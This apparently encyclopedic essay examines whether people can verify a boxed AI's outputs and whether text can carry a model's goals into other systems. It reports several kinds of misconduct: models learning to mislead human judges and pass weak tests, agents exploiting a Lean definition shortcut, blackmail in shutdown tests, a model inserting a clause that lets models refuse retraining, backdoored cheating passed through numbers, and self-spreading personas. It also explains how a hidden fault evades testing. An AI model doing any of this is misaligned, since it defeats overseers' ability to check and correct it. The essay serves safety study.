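### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned software, physics and computer chips. A customer who can't design a graphics chip can test whether one works by running programs on it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of its author's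 disagreement with Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy.

Other readers objected that his examples involve people who want to produce good work. Checking may be much harder if the author wants to deceive the checker. Even honest mistakes can be hard to find. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw.

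Christiano accepted that someone could build a chip that only looks useful, but thought this would be much harder than building a useful one. He also thought that if a third person explained why the chip was useless, recognizing that the explanation was right would be much easier than building the deceptive chip. Jan Leike, another safety researcher, uses the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but they can more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out.

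Even if Christiano is right that checking work is easier than producing it, checking may still be too hard for a gatekeeper. Checking a design might take a hundredth of the effort of producing it and still take longer than a human career.

### A formal proof

Christiano's claim holds best for a proof that a computer can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People then only have to check that the statement means what they intended.

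In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and computer science, all with proofs in Lean. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes. People had to read only the statements, which were about 1/380 the size of the proofs. One disputed statement is 223 lines long, which a reader with the right expertise could get through in an afternoon.

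The statement files define their own 218 terms instead of taking them from Lean's main library, so someone has to compare each definition with the term's usual meaning. For the disputed statement, that person must be a specialist in a small branch of algebra who also reads Lean fluently, and such people are hard to find. OpenAI's project file lists the work as reviewed by AI agents.

Kallel and El Louadi also describe a slip in an earlier project, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about how densely equal spheres can be packed. The theorem says that within a ball of radius *r*, the density of a packing is at most

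π/√18 + *c*/*r*

The intended claim was that a single number *c* works for every packing. The formal statement was weaker because it let each packing have its own *c*. The two versions contain the same formula and differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a *c*". Nobody was trying to mislead anyone, and the team was unusually careful.

An AI searching for any way to pass may find such gaps more often. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of agents whose work on 34 of 71 tasks was accepted by Lean because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

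Proofs in ordinary prose take far more work to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. Two or three mathematicians had refereed the proofs and found 24 errors in 13 of them. Experts can catch mistakes in such work, but the count excludes any they missed.

### A program with tests

People can run a program, but they see only what it does on the inputs they try. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students who knew Python to judge programs written by a model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, usually with simple inputs. Each programming problem came with about 34 tests, which other people had written without a time limit.

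Suppose a program gives the wrong result on 1 percent of inputs. The chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests is

0.99<sup>n</sup>

A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs would pass two random tests 98 percent of the time and 34 random tests 71 percent of the time. A tester would need about 300 random tests for a 95 percent chance of catching the fault. Programmers can do better than random testing by choosing inputs where faults tend to occur, such as empty lists, negative numbers and very large values.

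Someone can hide a fault from random testing by making a program misbehave only when a 64-bit number takes one particular value. A million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding the fault, so the tester would have to read the code and notice the condition.

Wen and colleagues trained their model to write programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write programs that were partly wrong and harder to read, but that passed all the tests people wrote. The model had no plan to deceive anyone, but its training rewarded any program that passed those two tests.

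Programmers can also protect themselves without judging the text, by running the program in a sandbox and stopping it if it tries something forbidden. Alice can't stop a drug this way once a patient has swallowed it.

### A policy recommendation

Suppose a health ministry asks a boxed model how to shorten waiting lists, and the model recommends paying hospitals a fixed fee for each operation. Officials can check the facts it cites and look at countries that have tried something similar. They can also introduce the fee in 20 districts chosen at random, leave 20 others as they are, and compare waiting times a year later.

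If waiting times fall in the 20 districts with the fee, the officials have learned a lot. But hospitals may have shortened their lists by treating the easiest patients first, and the officials will find out only if somebody measured it. The trial also can't show what happens when every district competes for the same surgeons, or how many students will still choose to become family doctors in ten years.

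Some of Christiano's critics argue that in many fields, most of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, so people without that skill can't check the work either. Christiano thinks that even in vague subjects such as philosophy and forecasting, people can judge ideas more easily than they can produce them, particularly if the ideas come with a convincing justification. But a language model can write a convincing justification for almost anything, so the justification is weak evidence unless people can check what it is based on.

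The same difficulty affects plans to have AI do research on AI safety. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can measure gains in AI capability by how much money the AI earns, but must rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether it is safe. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is more hopeful, because some parts of safety research are easier to evaluate than others. Officials could similarly split a recommendation into parts and act first on those they can test.

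### What a filter can and can't guarantee

Operators could also have a program screen the text before anyone reads it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any string, whether the policy forbids it.

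An algorithm that decides the policy is already a perfect guard. A perfect guard also provides an algorithm for deciding the policy. To find out whether a string is forbidden, someone can search the model's possible prompts and random choices until they find a combination that produces the string, then check whether the guard blocks it. This search always succeeds eventually.

For some policies, no algorithm can judge every output correctly. Suppose a policy forbids programs that would delete the user's files. For any program *P*, someone can write a second program that simulates *P* harmlessly and then deletes the files if *P* finishes. The second program is forbidden exactly when *P* finishes, so a perfect guard could tell whether any program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. For a policy like this, every guard misjudges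 infinitely many outputs, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless ones.

The theorem has limited implications for ordinary filters because it assumes that a model's outputs can be any length, while real models stop at some limit. With a limit, the number of possible outputs is finite, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if only as a table with a verdict for each output. For answers of 500 tokens, the table could need 10<sup>2,500</sup> entries. Nobody could build a table that large, but the theorem doesn't rule out a compact guard that gives the same verdicts.

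The theorem also does not show that filters make mistakes often. A filter could misjudge infinitely many strings, none of which a model will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks harmless ones less often than that rate, though no single method finds such guards for every policy. A low average error is less reassuring if the model, or a person using it, is searching for the rare harmful output that gets through.

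Amer and colleagues also consider messages that lead the recipient to do harm, the case closest to a gatekeeper's situation. Their proof requires a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and Amer and colleagues state that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion."

A gatekeeper also has to judge only one program, so they don't need a method that works for every possible program. They can refuse the program if they don't understand it. They will reject some good programs this way, but that may be acceptable.

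Amer and colleagues get a better result for a monitor that watches a running program. If somebody has listed the harmful actions, and the monitor can see and stop every action, it can enforce the list perfectly. It only has to recognize that a file is about to be deleted, not predict whether the program will ever delete one. This result favors controlling what an agent does over judging what it writes. But the monitor in the box can't stop what a person does after reading a message.

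### Experiments on human judges

Wen and colleagues also recruited 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Each answer came with an argument for it. The judges accepted 41 percent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgment, and 65 percent afterwards, although its accuracy had hardly improved. Yudkowsky had argued in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* that human raters make predictable errors, and that a system trained on their ratings would learn those errors too.

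The judges had three minutes per question. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens long and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they had to rely on the model's argument.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined that study's code and reported serious faults. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that in about 87 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The program that scored its answers was given none of the passage, so the model could earn a higher score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and it no longer gained reward by giving less accurate answers.

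They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still evidence that hurried people accept many wrong answers, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training makes this much worse.

Later experiments give people more time or more help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each of them eight answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem, and they earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report imply these rates:

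| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people accept both right and wrong answers. Their figures support this only weakly, because acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of five or six points could be chance. But in every condition, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

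Students with some training in a subject can do just as badly. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared several models' answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, no model matched the official solution, but the students called a wrong answer correct in 68 percent of their judgments.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who received structured help were no more accurate overall, even though participants in the second study could search the internet freely. The methods were simple and the questions had only two possible answers, so a better method might still work.

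The most developed alternative is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate applies Christiano's point about criticism, because each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

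| Who advised the human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two models debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two models debating, with judges combining their votes by weight | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judges gained nothing from the conversation. Their position resembled that of a gatekeeper alone with a boxed system. Debate helped them, but their accuracy of 57.6 percent was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. When weaker language models were the judges, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

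Several weak checks can together make a strong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 10 and 5 percent, a false claim gets through at most 15 percent of the time. If it has to pass three such checks, and their errors are independent, it gets through at most about once in 300 attempts. But a model could make the errors less independent by steering the conversation towards questions its reader handles badly, so the limit for each check has to hold whatever the model has already said.

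Human judges may also fall behind as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger side improved. The paper also cites findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, though they also become better critics.

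### Right answers marked wrong

Checkers can also reject good answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from experts who had already solved them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and software tools, got 49 right. The graders had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

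An expert who defers to a correct answer looks much like one misled by a wrong answer. These experts could check by redoing a calculation and comparing numbers that nobody could have guessed, but the health ministry has no calculation to redo. People also looked again because an expert and the model disagreed, so a mistake that both made would probably have gone unnoticed.

Sometimes a checker sees an error in a text only because the text was altered before it reached them. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an apparent error in one of OpenAI's ten proofs. A bar over a symbol showed that a formula referred to the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to refer to the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and those who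 raised it withdrew it after looking at the original.

Another of the ten proofs refutes an algebra conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a critique claimed within a day that the proof's construction lacked a property it needed. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. The critique also seemed to be machine-generated. Some onlookers decided which side was right by asking language models. Sienicki and Sienicki report that a separate construction has since confirmed that the conjecture is false.

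The episode shows a limit to Christiano's hope that people can recognize a good criticism. Only a few specialists could tell whether this criticism was sound, and an AI can produce such criticisms as easily as proofs.

An expert who has objected to a model's answers several times and been wrong has good reason to trust the model over their next objection. If the model is right 49 times in 50, the expert will usually do better by trusting it. The same habit would make the expert more likely to accept a harmful answer from a system that saved one for an important question.

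## Whether text can carry a model's goals into other systems

In the earlier examples, people outside the box kept their own goals. Alice wanted a cure, and the system could exploit that wish without changing it. A stronger claim is that text can also cause goal transfer, which passes on the model's own goals. Keeping the weights in the box would then do much less good, because a goal can fit into one sentence. Even people who deny that language models have goals can ask whether a model's dispositions spread this way.

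A borrowed phrase or a changed opinion doesn't show that text has carried a goal. A reasonable test has two conditions:

1. The receiver pursues the same end in situations that the text did not describe.
2. The text spread because it served that end.

A parrot that learns to say "Vote for Smith" from a canvasser meets neither condition. Someone who reads Smith's pamphlet, joins the campaign and thinks up new ways to win votes, including handing out the pamphlet, meets both. A girl who grows up as thrifty as her grandmother meets the first but probably not the second, since she heard her grandmother's remarks because they lived in the same house.

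### Number sequences from a model that loves cats

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with freely available models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen:

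1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw away any reply that contained anything else.
3. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned cats.

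A gatekeeper who read the numbers would have found nothing to object to, but student models trained on them sometimes became markedly fond of cats and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" When the favorite animal was the wolf, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent in one set-up.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's shifts the student's weights by about

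η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether the two shifts point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ · η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed at all, the student moves in that direction, even when the inputs are only lists of numbers.

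The proof requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. If they start with different weights, the weight at the same place in the file has a different function in each model, so imitating the teacher's outputs should not be expected to reproduce Δ. The theorem also covers only one small training step, and it assumes that training changed the teacher's weights. It therefore doesn't apply to the teacher that loves cats, because only that teacher's instruction changed.

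In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also covers instructions. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. They measured this vector by averaging the activations under that instruction and subtracting the average under a neutral one. Students trained on the number sequences learned a very similar vector.

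When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they undid the shift a student had learned, more than half of its new preference disappeared. They could also predict which of 16 animals would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't change Qwen's preferences, and neither did the number sequences.

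The same account explains why the effect fails between unrelated models. Each model represents cats in its own way, so a vector that leaves traces in one model's numbers has little meaning in another. Blank and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model's own vectors helped it predict numbers another model had written. Vectors from a model called OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but the vectors of two OLMo models from the same family helped predict each other's numbers.

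### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 addition has only 65,536. The transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw transfer only with low-rank training.

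The prompt mattered just as much. These are the results for wolves at rank 32, where the prompt is an opening line that tells the model its name and its maker:

| Prompt during training | Prompt during testing | Answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen" | "You are ChatGPT" | 19.9% |
| "You are Qwen" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 95.7% |
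| "You are ChatGPT" | None | 13.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 0.7% |

A student model that expresses a love of wolves under one name but almost never mentions them under another hasn't acquired much of a goal. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose the methods behind the service they used to train those models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Nief and colleagues' explanation applies to them.

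Student models can pick up more than a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters from unrelated data, reaching 59.8 percent accuracy. The best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3 to 48.8 percent, so a single vector can't fully explain the result. The same researchers also passed on a backdoor, a behavior that appears only under a particular condition. After training only on numbers, students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of episodes of a game. This is more worrying than a preference for an animal because a habit of cheating could do harm, and someone reading the training data would have seen only numbers.

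The copy can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 color preferences and found that students often picked up a preference related to the teacher's. A system that tried to pass on a precise goal this way might pass on only a similar one.

A model can also pass on a preference through numerical scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model with a hidden preference as a judge to score another model's replies, and training rewarded the replies that scored well. The preference passed through the scores, though they found no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Limiting a boxed system's output to a number may therefore not make it safe if developers use its numbers as rewards.

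Developers can look for such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes finding them in the student's weight changes without seeing the training data. It also mentions a method by Hu and colleagues that recovers the teacher's trait from the data alone.

For a boxed system to use subliminal learning, somebody would have to train another model derived from the same base model on its output. This is plausible, because developers often train one model to imitate another, for example to make a cheaper version. But the system would be relying on the people most able to inspect both models. And in the cat experiments, nothing suggests that the teacher chose its numbers to pass on its love of cats. The instruction to love cats slightly changed the numbers it produced, and the researchers then trained the other model on them.

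### Documents and stories about AI

Text can also change a model through its explicit meaning. A reader or filter can notice this route more easily, but it should work even between models that don't share a starting model, because any model that learns from text can learn from its meaning.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately used text written by language models to shape a model's behavior. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads company email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. It can then try to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Language models had written both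 the stories and the documents.

After training on stories that weren't about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories described only a difficult conversation with a user. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, a model falls back on expectations about AI that it learned from its original training data, much of it probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name.

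This is the best evidence that text about AI can change what a model does in situations the text never mentions. It's less clear that a boxed system could exploit this. Kutasov and colleagues trained on the stories in a separate stage, and the smaller set came to 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words. Mixed into ten trillion tokens of other text, those stories would make up about one token in 700,000. If a boxed system's writing merely ended up on the internet, it would be diluted in the same way and would also have to get through any filters the developer uses.

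People also chose the aims in this experiment. Models wrote the stories, but Anthropic decided what kind of character the stories should teach. The division of labor isn't always this clear. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its contributors, and a model that helps write the text used to train its successors can influence them more directly than it could by posting on a forum.

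In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) thinks he caught a model writing its own goals into another model's training documents unprompted. He had asked Claude Opus 5.5 for documents that would train a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause he hadn't asked for, under which a model may decline to carry out "a change it finds abhorrent". Lundqvist reports that the trained model's rate of consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero however many of the documents were used. The clause may have undermined the training, or it may have made no difference because the model would have refused anyway, so the result doesn't establish that one model protected another.

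When Lundqvist pressed Claude, it said it had most likely copied a common idea. This explanation is weak evidence too. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) points out that unrequested initiative can look like sabotage, and that a model's apology proves nothing about its motives. Lundqvist could learn more by requesting the same documents many times from several models, with and without the clause, and training on each set. If only some models kept adding the clause, and the models trained on their versions became more willing to refuse, he would have evidence that text can carry a model's goals into other systems.

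### Personas that users pass on

People can also spread a model's text. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases of one pattern. A user, typically in April 2025, reports that a chatbot, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o, has "awakened" as a persona with its own name. The persona writes about spirals, recursion and its own self-awareness, and the user begins to post its writings, often in many forums at once. In some cases, the AI eventually writes almost everything the account posts.

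Lopez sorts many of these writings by what they do:

- A seed is a short prompt that brings out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot.
- A spore is a longer record of one particular persona, which lets a user revive it in a new conversation or in another company's model.
- A manifesto sets out the persona's beliefs. Some manifestos state openly that their purpose is to get into the training data of future models.

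Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half of them worked. One commenter, who had spent months absorbed in such a relationship, reported reviving the same persona in models from several companies, though models that reason at length before answering soon dropped it. If that is right, text in a prompt can easily carry a persona between unrelated models, which number sequences fail to do. But the persona, like a goal given in a prompt, lasts only for that conversation unless the user pastes the text in again.

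When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, many of the users Lopez describes mourned it as a friend or lover. They joined a campaign that got the company to restore the model within days. Of the events Lopez describes, this comes closest to people outside a box acting to keep a model running. But grief is enough to explain the campaign, since people also campaign to save television programs.

Lopez's evidence has limits. She worked alone from public posts and found only a few full transcripts, so she usually couldn't tell how much of a persona came from the user. Her sample also missed people whose chatbots never "awakened", because they had nothing to post. Her estimate of the total, from about 2,000 cases to tens of thousands, is a guess. She thinks most cases are harmful enough to justify the word "parasite", a claim one commenter called deeply unsupported. She accepts that words like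 "trying" may not apply to a persona at all.

Several commenters thought she had attributed agency to the wrong thing. One compared the model to a curved mirror that enlarges people's half-formed ideas and reflects them back. Another compared the seeds to chain letters, which prompt people to copy them but have no aims.

Similar texts don't prove that one persona came from another. Two of Anthropic's models drifted into similar spiritual themes when left to talk. A commenter noted that the training data of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, probably ended before anyone had recorded GPT-4o writing about spirals. Models trained on the same books and websites may develop the same persona independently.

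### Sydney and other text that models find

A model may also come across another system's text while performing a task. An early case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and declared its love for users or threatened them. Users published the transcripts, and journalists wrote about them. The chatbot could search the web, so it could then read reports of its own behavior.

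Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the confidential instructions of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, asked it what it thought of him. It searched for his name, found his posts and described him as a threat to its security and privacy. The chatbot didn't otherwise remember earlier conversations, so the web gave it a memory that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, but the transcripts stayed online, where later models could learn from them. One of Lopez's commenters names Sydney as a likely ancestor of the spiral personas, though nobody has traced the connection.

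The search results can't have created Sydney, because the chatbot behaved this way before anyone had written about it. At most, they gave the chatbot a description of an earlier conversation when it started a new one. People shared the transcripts because they were strange and alarming. This didn't help Sydney, because the publicity led Microsoft to restrict it.

Agents now read a lot of text written by other models. One agent may give another a task, leave notes in a shared file, or summarize a long job for the copy that takes over. An agent that reads a goal in such text readily adopts it, as one would expect from Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, where a line in the prompt was enough. Operators usually want this, since an agent planning a trip has to be able to tell a helper to find cheap flights.

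An aim the operators never set could enter agents' notes and outlast the conversation in which it arose. Operators can reduce this risk by reading the notes, deleting them between jobs, and building agents that treat other agents' text as information and take instructions only from people. But people run large teams of agents partly to avoid reading everything the agents write.

### Traits that spread without a plan

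Applied to these cases, the two conditions give quite different results:

| Case | Same end in new situations? | Did the text spread because it served that end? |
|---|---|---|
| A love of animals passes through numbers | Barely, since a new prompt can remove it | No, researchers chose the data |
| A habit of cheating passes through numbers | Shown only in one game | No, researchers chose the data |
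| Stories about well-behaved AIs | Yes, in part | Yes, but the end was Anthropic's |
| Claude's unrequested clause | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spiral personas | Partly, while the text is in the prompt | Possibly, with users doing the spreading |
| Sydney's transcripts | Doubtful | No, people shared them as news |
| One agent gives another a task | Yes, while the task is in the prompt | Yes, and usually the end is the operators' |

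Text can evidently carry a goal from one system to another, because people use it that way whenever they delegate. None of the cases clearly shows a model passing a goal of its own to another system by choosing its words for that purpose. The spiral personas are the hardest case to judge, because a text may spread as if someone had planned it even when nobody did.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one reader in 50 tries a seed, it works half the time, and one in five of the users for whom it works posts a new seed. Each seed then needs 500 readers to replace itself. If each gets 1,000, the number of seeds doubles every round until willing readers run out. This calculation doesn't depend on what any model wants. Seeds that flatter people into posting will outnumber seeds that don't, just as chain letters that promise good luck outnumber those that promise nothing. Biological parasites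 don't plan either, and *Persona Parasitology* (2026) examines what the comparison with them predicts.

A better sign of a plan would be a change of method when the old one stops working. An experimenter could tell the cat-loving teacher that its numbers will train an unrelated model. If the teacher were trying to spread its love of cats and knew how subliminal learning works, it would look for another way. Lopez recommends that developers remove spiral texts from training data. If a persona learned of this and rewrote its manifesto without the word "spiral", that would be some evidence of a plan. If the word gradually disappeared from thousands of posts, that would be much weaker evidence, because the filter alone would favor texts without it.

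A boxed system would have trouble giving another model a lasting goal through its text, even if it planned to. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Earlier work at Anthropic found that training on model-written documents sometimes, but not always, implants genuine beliefs. Anthropic's researchers can choose all the data, repeat the training and inspect the result, none of which a boxed system could do if somebody else trained a model on its text.

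Kutasov and colleagues found that the kind of training text matters a great deal. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations closely resembling those in the tests, its rate of bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the tests and better on a broader audit. Training on test-like cases had not improved the broader measures.

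If the same holds for unwanted aims, a manifesto that argues for its conclusions is more likely than a list of numbers to carry those aims into another system, but a filter could also catch it far more easily. However, even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

Harmful dispositions may spread more readily than this suggests. Nief and colleagues cite work on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on one narrow task behaved badly in many unrelated ways. A disposition can therefore generalize widely by accident, although developers often fail to make a particular one generalize on purpose. A boxed system would have the same difficulty choosing which dispositions it passed on.
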